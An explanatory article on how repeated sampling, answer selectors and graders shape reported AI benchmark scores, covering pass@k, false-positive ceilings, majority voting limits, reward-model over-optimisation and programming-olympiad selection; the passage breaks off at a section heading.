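# How reliable are the models that pick and grade answers when an AI capability is claimed?

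## How a system that tries many times is scored

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Many AI systems take advantage of this by running a model on the same task anywhere from a few times to thousands of times, then using a rule or a second model to choose which answer to submit. This practice has several names, including repeated sampling, best-of-N and test-time scaling. The system's score depends on the model that wrote the answers, how many tries it had, how the system chose among them, and who or what graded the submitted answer.

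In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports three scores for o1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a fifteen-question contest for strong high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% (11.1 problems out of 15). With 64 attempts per problem and a vote for the most common answer, it scored 83% (12.5 problems). With 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function to rank them, it scored 93% (13.9 problems).

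The same o1 model gets different AIME scores depending on how many attempts it makes and how the final answer is chosen. OpenAI's announcement opened by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the US, a rank based on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which took 1,000 attempts and a scoring function. Someone who asks once should expect a score closer to 74%. The public couldn't get even that on the day of the announcement, because OpenAI released the earlier o1-preview, which averaged 44.6% on a single attempt.

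All of these figures are correct, and OpenAI labelled each one, but comparing figures of different kinds can mislead. In February 2025 xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced that its Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, using a vote over 64 attempts. Grok 3 scored 77.3% on a single attempt, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025), and an OpenAI employee pointed out that the voted score was being compared with a single-attempt score of 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini. When both models are scored on a single attempt, o3-mini ranks above Grok 3.

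### Generator, selector and grader

A candidate is one complete answer, program or proof from one attempt at a task. The generator is the model that produces the candidates. The selector is the part of the system that chooses which candidate to submit, without access to the answer key. The grader is whatever decides whether the submitted answer counts as right.

The selector is part of the system that the grader measures. Replacing the selector therefore makes a new system, which may deserve a new score, whereas replacing the grader can change the score but not the system. The literature makes this distinction harder to follow because "verifier" can mean either. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the verifier is the grader; in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), it is a model that helps to pick the answer.

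The same software can also both pick an answer and grade it, with large effects on the score. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem had a set of unit tests (short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the correct result). A fine-tuned version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When the researchers generated 100 candidates per problem and submitted the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. When they used the benchmark's own unit tests to pick the candidate, the score was 77.5%. That last figure is the share of problems for which at least one candidate passed the tests, and no deployable system could be expected to match it by this method, because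 the tests used for grading also picked the answer. The paper acknowledges this and compares the method to an oracle that knows the tests in advance.

Careful experiments keep the answer key out of the data the selector receives. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) describes a good procedure for this. The candidates are generated and frozen, then stripped of reference answers and correctness labels. Every selector runs on the same stripped pool, and the labels are reattached only after each selector has returned its choice. An automatic check rejects any input that still has a field with a name like "gold" or "answer_key".

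### Kinds of selector

The simplest selector is a majority vote, which submits the answer that the most candidates share and needs no further model. It adds almost no computation to the sampling, and it works well when a model's wrong answers differ from one another while its right answers match. But it considers only how often each answer appears, so a right answer that appears once loses to a more common wrong one. Agrawal and colleagues measured this loss for small open models with four candidates per problem. The share of problems with at least one right answer among the four exceeded the share that the vote got right by 6 percentage points on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 12 on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and 18 on JEEBench, a harder set. Voting also requires answers that can match, and two correct proofs or programs are rarely identical, so those tasks need another selection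 method.

One way to choose among a system's answers is to train a model to score them. An outcome verifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, gives each whole answer a single score. OpenAI's "learned scoring function" may be of this kind, though the company gave no details. A process reward model instead scores each step of the reasoning, so an early mistake can count against a solution even if its last line looks plausible.

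An ordinary language model can also judge answers with only a prompt. It typically writes a critique before giving a verdict. Agrawal and colleagues built a judge that must quote the facts in the problem that each solution relies on, mark whether the solution uses them correctly, and find the first step where the solutions diverge. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) had a model check every candidate against a list of requirements and record each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown.

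Pairwise comparison selects an answer through a series of matches between two candidates. In *GRACE*, Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) ran a knockout tournament among programs that answer questions about tables of data. In each match, a model is given two programs and a preview of their output, and must list concrete defects in both before naming a winner. The researchers chose this design because earlier work found that language models compare two answers more reliably than they score one in isolation or rank many at once, but they did not test that finding themselves.

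All of these selectors make mistakes. Two rates describe the mistakes of any selector or checker that accepts or rejects candidates one by one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) defines the true-positive rate as the probability of accepting a right candidate and the false-positive rate as the probability of accepting a wrong one. A sound checker has a false-positive rate of zero. The main example is a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Its guarantee covers the statement as written in the formal language, which may not be the statement a mathematician had in mind. Unit tests give a weaker assurance, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested input. The difference matters most in long searches, where even a low false-positive rate can limit the benefit of extra attempts.

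### Coverage and how to estimate it

Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one of k candidates is right. Most papers call it pass@k. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k candidates per task and see whether any is right, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues proposed drawing a larger number n, counting the number c that are right, and computing for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

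where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k candidates picked at random from the n are all wrong. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model gets two of ten attempts at a task right, and we want to calculate pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them include only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A shorter method takes the observed success rate of 0.2 and computes 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. The longer formula became standard because the shorter one gives results that are too low on average.

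Some researchers regard coverage as the best measure of what a model can do. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, takes this view because voting and best-of-N can miss right answers that the model is able to produce. Voting does discard right answers, but coverage becomes less informative as k, the number of attempts, grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves that, as k grows without limit, coverage approaches the share of tasks that the model has a nonzero chance of solving. For example, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times per problem would have a coverage of about 63% without doing any mathematics.

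Coverage and single-attempt accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Training may make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, while making it stop solving harder ones that it used to solve only rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* therefore plots the whole curve from one attempt to 256. The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, can also depend on the number of attempts. For one of the Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature produces more varied candidates, which are worse on average but more likely to include a right one.

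### Splitting the score into generation and selection

When a system submits one of its candidates, the submission can be right only if the pool held a right candidate and the selector picked one. This gives an exact identity:

selected accuracy = coverage × conditional selection accuracy

Selected accuracy is the share of tasks on which the submitted candidate is right. Conditional selection accuracy counts only tasks with at least one right candidate, and is the share of those on which the selector picks a right one.

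Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks. Its generator produces at least one right candidate on 80 of them, and its selector submits a right one on 60 of those 80. Coverage is then 80%, conditional selection accuracy is 75%, and selected accuracy is 60%. Of the 40 tasks the system fails, 20 fail at generation and 20 at selection. The selection gap is coverage minus selected accuracy, here 20 points. A perfect selector would close this gap but could not raise accuracy above 80%, because the remaining 20 tasks have no right candidate. Accuracy can exceed that limit only if the system generates new candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa did this by feeding the judge's criticisms back to the generator.

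Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, called for separately measuring coverage, conditional selection accuracy and the accuracy of the returned answer. This critical review, which searched the literature up to September 2026, asked when a team can use published results to decide how to spend a budget. Emadi repeatedly faulted studies for counting success before the system has chosen an answer. Such a study might count a system as successful when at least one of its 100 answers is right, but a user who receives one answer benefits only if something selects a right one.

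An invented example in the review shows how the distinction between coverage and selected accuracy changes a decision. A team can use 12 units per task. Each candidate takes one unit to generate and has a 20% chance of being right. One selector uses another 0.1 units per candidate and finds a right answer 65% of the time when there is one. The team can then generate ten candidates, which gives 89% coverage and 58% selected accuracy. A better selector uses 0.8 units per candidate and succeeds 95% of the time. The team can then generate only six candidates, so coverage falls to 74%, but selected accuracy rises to 70%. If the first selector's success rate stays at 65%, adding candidates cannot raise selected accuracy above that. The constant rate is a simplification because, as Emadi noted, real selectors may do better or worse as the pool grows.

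*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five low-cost models on 100 contest problems. Each model wrote three programs per problem, then read its own three and chose one to submit. Of the 500 pools of three programs, 457 contained a working program (91% coverage), and 376 led to a correct submission. Selected accuracy was therefore 75% across all pools, and conditional selection accuracy was 82% across the pools that contained a working program. In 64 of the 81 lost cases, the judging stage produced no valid choice, and in only 17 did it choose a wrong program. A fallback rule that submits the first non-empty program when the judge gives no usable answer raised the number of correct submissions to 437 at no extra cost.

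The judge with its fallback has a conditional selection accuracy of 96% (437 out of 457). Yang and colleagues also sorted the pools by their contents and compared the judge with a rule that uses no model. The rule runs each program on the sample inputs printed with the problem and submits the program that passes the most of them.

| Programs in the pool | Pools | Right: judge alone | Right: judge with fallback | Right: sample inputs |
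|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 359 | 315 | 359 | 359 |
| Some right, some wrong | 98 | 61 | 78 | 94 |
| All wrong | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 457 pools with at least one working program, 359 contained only working programs, so any selector that returned a program would succeed on them. Only the other 98 pools, which mixed working and failing programs, test how well a selector chooses. On those, the judge with fallback was right 80% of the time and selection by sample inputs 96%, a much wider gap than their 96% and 99% across all 457 pools. A random pick from a mixed pool would succeed between one-third and two-thirds of the time, since one or two of its three programs work.

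This is why conditional selection accuracy should come with a second figure for mixed pools alone. In the example of 100 tasks, suppose all the candidates were right on 50 of the 80 covered tasks. The selector could not have missed those 50, which make up most of its 60 successes. On the other 30 covered tasks, where its choice mattered, it picked a right answer only 10 times.

### Stating a claim in full

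Yang and colleagues describe a measured success rate as an estimate for the stated configuration, "rather than an intrinsic property of the model". On that view, certifying a capability claim means stating the system, the number of attempts per task, the selector, the grader and the score. Changing any of these produces a different claim that needs its own evidence.

The grader also affects the score, and it is the easiest factor to overlook. In the same experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model used for comparison, scored 93% on the programming problems with one attempt each. Six of its seven failures were programs that called numpy, a common numerical library missing from the grading environment. With numpy installed, all six passed and the score rose to 99%. On the mathematics problems, a rule-based grader marked 186 of the answers chosen by the judge with fallback as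 correct, while a small grading model marked 194 of the same answers as correct. Graders can differ even more when the task is to write a proof and a model awards the marks.

Emadi would also report what information the system could use and how much compute it used. The review applies this test to a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues, which compares making extra attempts with using a larger model. Their main result sorts problems by difficulty using the answer key, which a deployed system would not have, although they also report a version that uses a learned verifier instead. Both versions estimate difficulty from 2,048 samples per question, which the stated budget leaves out.

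OpenAI's highest figure is for o1 with 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function, which averaged 13.9 out of 15 (93%) on the 2024 AIME, graded against the contest's answer key. OpenAI published no coverage figure for the 1,000 attempts, but coverage and the selector's success rate on covered problems multiply to 93%, so each must be at least 93%. The rise from 83% can't be attributed to the selector or the number of attempts alone, because OpenAI changed both together. A vote over the same 1,000 candidates would show how much of the ten-point gain came from the scoring function.

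## Controlled experiments with faulty selectors

One way to measure how much a selector's mistakes affect the score is to take a perfect selector and add mistakes at a known rate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) did this with OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, on the grade-school math word problems of GSM8K. The model answered 512 questions 32 times each, and every selector chose from the same 16,384 answers, so any difference between two scores comes from selection alone.

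Hou's perfect selector compares each final answer with the reference answer. Hou then reversed each verdict with a fixed probability. Reversing 10% of verdicts gives a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A separate version checked only whether the response had the required formatting tags.

| Selector | Selected accuracy | Conditional selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 77.2% | 100% |
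| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 69% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 59% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 37% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 28% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | 27% |
| None (one random answer) | 20.9% | 27% |

The perfect selector's score equals the coverage. A selector that is right nine times out of ten does much worse because wrong candidates outnumber right ones by almost four to one. On a question with the average success rate, 32 candidates include about 6.7 right answers and 25.3 wrong ones. The selector accepts about 6.0 of the right ones and 2.5 of the wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is right about 70% of the time. With 30% of verdicts reversed, it accepts 4.7 right answers and 7.6 wrong ones, and that share drops to 38%. With half of them reversed, the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

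The measured scores of 53% and 29% are below 70% and 38% because questions differ in difficulty. On 23% of the questions, no candidate was right, so anything the selector accepted was wrong. When just one of the 32 candidates is right, a selector with a 10% error rate accepts it 90% of the time but also accepts about three wrong ones, so the system submits the right answer only about 27% of the time.

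The format check fails for a different reason. It makes no random errors, but whether a response is well formed has little to do with whether it is correct. On GSM8K's full test set, 94% of the model's responses were well formed and 18.3% were correct. Discarding the malformed responses raises the share of correct answers only to 19.4%.

*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026), a paper on robots that choose among possible actions, subtracts what a selector loses by choosing badly from the most that a perfect choice could add to a random pick. In Hou's experiment, a perfect choice adds 56 points. The selector with 10% of its verdicts reversed keeps 32 of those points, or 57%, and the one with 30% reversed keeps 14%.

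Hou also used the faulty checkers as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more attempts like those that score well. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from an error-free reward. Training averages over about 20,000 verdicts, so random errors largely cancel. A selector submits only one candidate per question, so a single false acceptance can make the answer wrong. A checker that works well as a training reward may therefore be a poor selector.

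### The false-positive ceiling

A short calculation shows why extra candidates can't make up for false positives. Suppose each candidate answer to a task is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the selector has a fixed true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). The system submits one of the accepted candidates at random, or nothing if the selector rejects them all.

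A given candidate is both right and accepted with probability p·TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)·FPR. Among accepted candidates, the share that are right is therefore

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this expression because drawing more of them produces more accepted right answers and more accepted wrong ones in the same proportion. Extra candidates only make it more likely that the selector accepts something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that selected accuracy with N candidates equals the share above multiplied by 1 − (1−s)^N, where s is the chance that the selector accepts any one candidate. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so selected accuracy approaches the share, which is its ceiling.

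The table below works this out for a selector with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1.

| Candidates | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Selected accuracy, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Selected accuracy, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 63% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 69% | 100% | 8% |

Coverage approaches 100% on both tasks, but selected accuracy stops at 69% on the easier task and 8% on the harder one. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by TPR/FPR, which is 9 here, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4 on the easier task, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11 on the harder one. To reach 90% on the harder task with the same TPR, the selector would need an FPR of about one in a thousand. People run long searches mostly on tasks where success is rare, and those tasks require the lowest false-positive rates. With a sound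 checker, selected accuracy can reach 100% on any task where the checker accepts some right candidate.

When there is only one candidate answer, filtering lowers accuracy because a rejected correct answer has no replacement. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found this with a coding agent and a model that scored its patches. Submitting every first attempt fixed 32.5% of software issues, while submitting only those that scored at least 0.5 fixed 25.1%.

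### Mixed tasks and repeated verdicts

A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so one has to compute the ceiling for each task and then average. Using the average success rate instead overestimates the ceiling, as it did for Hou's questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example from 128 problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, succeeds in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. On those, even a small false-positive rate means that very few accepted answers are right.

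Adding a second generator brings a limited gain because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on the MATH problems correlate at 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures were independent.

Asking an unreliable judge several times and taking the majority verdict would remove most errors if they were independent, but a judge that misjudges an answer once will often misjudge it again. Agrawal and colleagues show how firmly a judge can err. In one GSM8K problem, Sara earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. The checking model copied that condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

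*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that taking the majority of k calls raises the ceiling exactly when it lowers FPR/TPR, because the ceiling depends on the selector only through that ratio. Suppose that 40% of candidates are right, and that a judge accepts 90% of the right ones on every call and rejects the other 10% on every call. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible enough to pass on 75% of calls, and the rest pass on 5% of calls. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers, while the majority of a great many calls accepts 60%, because every plausible one now gets through. The TPR stays at 90%, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

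The paper then tested the condition on public data from eight language-model judges. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the candidate answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The extra calls changed the accuracy of the selected answers by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from one call to nine cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the accuracy of the selected answers by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

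Even this gain was less than half the 10 points forecast from the judges' average error rates. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, so a single pair of error rates for a judge, averaged across a whole benchmark, can give a misleading prediction of a system's score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring the judge on a small labelled sample of the tasks instead. Forecasts made this way came within 0.2 points of the actual GPQA gain.

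If the system instead submits the highest-scored candidate, the formula for accepted candidates no longer applies. As N grows, the winner's score moves towards the top of the range, so accuracy approaches the share of right answers among the highest-scoring candidates. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all candidates a judge would accept. The paper compared the two methods using Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak verifiers into one. On MATH-500, submitting Weaver's top-scored candidate gave 86–93% accuracy, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call per candidate.

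### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the argument about false positives before these experiments, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied short Python programs, using HumanEval, the 164 problems written for Codex, and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. Both come with unit tests, and other researchers had since added many more to each. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the selector and the extended tests as the grader, so they could count the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

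The errors were mostly ordinary bugs. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and one program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Tests in large software projects also miss bugs like these.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false positives, measured as the share of accepted programs that are wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* instead measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and reports that this rate rises on HumanEval from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. The findings are compatible because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the tests miss a larger share of them. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and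 2% of its wrong programs pass, then out of 100 programs the tests accept 10 right ones and about 2 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, the tests accept 90 right programs and 3 wrong ones, so only about 3% of the accepted programs are wrong.

An error rate measured with one generator may therefore not hold for another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that adjusting the threshold can correct for this in selectors that give scores. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When the threshold was reset so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only 9 did. Tests that only pass or fail a program can't be corrected this way because they have no threshold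 to adjust.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. They gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8, and ignored the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. Easy tasks yield an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. At a penalty of 4, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only if the probability that it is correct is above 80%, and programs for the hardest tasks may never reach that.

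According to their abstract, the best number of attempts is often below ten, but this depends on wrong programs being penalized. If a wrong program scores no lower than an empty submission, extra attempts never lower the expected score in this setting. The best number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, whose share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, than for Llama-3.1-70B, whose share rose steeply.

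The paper's most quoted claim is that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. This holds if the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt exceeds the weak model's accuracy among its accepted programs, which is the ceiling on what resampling can achieve. Whether it does depends on the two models, the tasks and the selector, so it has to be measured. If a weak model's ceiling is 85%, it can't match a model that scores 90% on one attempt, but it may match one that scores 80%. The argument also assumes that the system has no way to choose among accepted programs and that its tests are fixed, since better tests would raise the ceiling and a sound checker would remove it.

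Results from mathematics show how much the choice of selector matters. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed public logs with 10,000 attempts per problem. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right on 93% of single attempts. The 8-billion-parameter version had a coverage of 100%, but a majority vote over its answers was right only 87% of the time. The smaller model would therefore beat a single attempt by the larger one if it had a perfect selector, but it does not with voting. On the harder MATH problems, the smaller model's coverage was 98%, while the larger model was right on 48% of single attempts, so a good selector could put the smaller model ahead.

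In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to score solutions and submitted the highest-scoring of 100. They found that this raised accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Their selector accepted some wrong solutions, so false positives alone don't stop a small model from matching a much bigger one. The claim by Stroebl and colleagues holds for pairs of models that satisfy the inequality, but not for weak and strong models in general.

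### How more candidates can make a learned selector worse

In the cases so far, false positives have only stopped accuracy from rising. Accuracy can also fall as the pool grows when the system submits the highest-scored candidate. For example, suppose 20% of candidates are right and a selector scores each one high, medium or low.

| Score | Share of right candidates | Share of wrong candidates | Chance that a candidate with this score is right |
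|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 1% | 33% |
| Medium | 78% | 4% | 83% |
| Low | 20% | 95% | 5% |

This selector is good for most purposes. It usually gives right candidates a medium score and wrong ones a low score. But a rare kind of wrong answer gets a high score, and because four in five candidates are wrong, these answers outnumber the right ones with high scores. Accuracy is 20% with one candidate and rises to 69% with ten, when the best score is usually medium. With 100 candidates, the pool will probably include a high score, and accuracy drops to 48%. It falls to 33% with 1,000, because a larger pool is more likely to include wrong answers with high scores.

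Cobbe and colleagues saw this pattern in 2021. They trained a generator from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained an outcome verifier on the results. With six-billion-parameter models, accuracy on new problems rose as the pool grew to 400 candidates, then began to fall. They suggested that the larger search found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, but they did not test this explanation separately.

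Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggested to them that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues. Some of the verifier's training labels were also wrong, because a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct. Most experiments used 100 candidates, which captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation. They also tried letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer, so that one high-scoring mistake could not decide the result alone.

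Researchers who train chatbots call the same effect over-optimisation. They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then search for responses that it scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models were trained on its labels, and the experiment tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold-standard model. With more search, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-N selection and with reinforcement learning.

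Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of training data limits the useful amount of search. In their model, the true quality of responses follows a bell curve. The best of N random draws from a bell curve beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log N), where σ is the spread. A perfect selector would therefore keep gaining as N grew, though ever more slowly, with 10,000 candidates giving only about 1.4 times the gain of 100. A selector that learned from M comparisons between responses can't do even that. Its gain grows roughly as

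√(min(log M, K))

where K measures how far selection shifts the output away from what the generator would normally produce. For best-of-N, K is at most log N. Once K passes roughly log M, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more search risks exploiting the selector's errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and trained selectors of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. The experiments measured quality on a continuous scale, and the judge was itself a model. They support Cobbe and colleagues' explanation, but they don't predict the number of candidates at which accuracy on mathematics problems would start to fall.

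A selector can also stop distinguishing between candidates. *Flash-BoN* (2026) used the reward model ImageReward to pick the best image from a growing pool. The winning score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch and stayed flat for the rest of a 300-second search. ImageReward gave later candidates nearly identical scores, and its picks converged on a narrow visual style regardless of the prompt.

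Ties like these make selection a random draw. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four responses with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four its top mark, the expected quality of the chosen response is 0.74, although one of quality 0.90 was available. Selection depends only on a judge's ability to separate several answers to the same prompt, which a judge can lack even if it agrees well with people across many different prompts.

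### Why majority voting stalls

A majority vote has no learned selector that can be misled, but its accuracy is still limited. Bay and Yearick prove that, as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question. Accuracy across a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions on which that answer is right.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time. If no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, a vote over enough attempts almost always picks the right answer. But if one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, the vote almost always picks that one. Voting then does worse on this question than a single attempt, even as coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, approaches 100%.

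Bay and Yearick measured the limit of voting on MATH-500, using 256 attempts per problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Single attempts were right about 27% of the time. The vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 attempts and hardly changed afterwards, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, climbed to 88%. So on 43% of the problems, the model had produced a right answer that the vote did not return.

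The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. In more than half of the problems solved by voting, right answers were in the minority but still more common than any single wrong answer.

*When More Sampling Hurts* finds that more samples can make a vote less accurate on individual questions. Across the benchmarks it measured, accuracy levelled off but did not collapse, because questions where voting helps offset those where it hurts. Drawing hundreds of extra answers for a vote therefore wastes most of them, unless the system has another way to recognise a right answer that few attempts reach.

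### A verifier that works backwards

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) describes a selector that can pick minority answers. An ordinary reasoning model reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. Korman trained a second copy, the inverse model, to write the reasoning from the question and the answer. To score a candidate without an answer key, the inverse model reads the question and the candidate's answer, and calculates how likely it would have been to write the candidate's reasoning. The training raised this likelihood for reasoning that led to right answers and lowered it for reasoning that led to wrong ones.

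Korman tested the method with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, drawing 32 candidates per question. The two tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The results cover only questions with both right and wrong candidates. On Countdown, majority voting picked a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, and the inverse model did so 3.1% of the time. On GSM8K, the inverse model was right on 76.5% of questions and majority voting on 75.4%, a difference within the noise for 472 questions.

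Splitting the questions by whether most candidates were right explains the contrast.

| Questions | Number | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right answers in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, right answers in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
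| GSM8K, right answers in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, the inverse model was twice as accurate as the vote on questions where only a minority of candidate answers were right, a gain of about 27 questions. On questions where most candidates were right, it lost about 23 by rejecting the vote's answer. A system could use the better method for each kind of question if it could distinguish them, but it can't do so directly without the answer key.

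The form of the answers may explain why the results were so much better on Countdown than on GSM8K. A Countdown answer is a full expression that reveals most of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number that many lines of reasoning could produce. Korman gives this as a main reason why the inverse model reconstructed reasoning better on Countdown, and it plausibly applies to selection too. The form of the answers also limits the practical value of the Countdown result, because a few lines of ordinary code can check without error whether an expression uses the given numbers and reaches the target. The inverse model would be most useful on tasks that have no such check, and GSM8K is closer to that than Countdown is.

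GSM8K is now useful for testing selectors only when the generator is weak. Agrawal and colleagues ran three open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters on it, with four attempts per question. The majority vote was right on 96.9% of questions, and at least one attempt was right on 99.0%, so even a perfect selector could have added only 2.1 points.

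## The informatics olympiad: thousands of programs, fifty submissions

A selector has far more to do in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) than on GSM8K. The IOI is a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students, with six problems spread over two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, split among subtasks with different limits on the input, so a slow or partial solution still earns some points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. The official judging software runs each submission on hidden tests and reports its score on every subtask. A contestant's score for a subtask is the best score from any of their submissions. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold.

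These rules make the contest a good test of selection. They cap submissions but not the number of programs a system may write beforehand, as *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, points out. An AI company can therefore generate thousands of programs per problem, and its score depends on which 50 it submits. A wrong submission only uses up one of the 50 slots, so false positives do much less harm here than in the calculations of Stroebl and colleagues.

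The official tests are also stricter than those of most benchmarks, which keeps the grader's error rate low, but even strict tests miss some faults. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 1,046 programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them.

Partial solutions earn credit at the IOI, so coverage is measured in points. It is the score a system would get if the official judge graded every program it wrote and kept the best result on each subtask.

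### Grouping programs by behaviour

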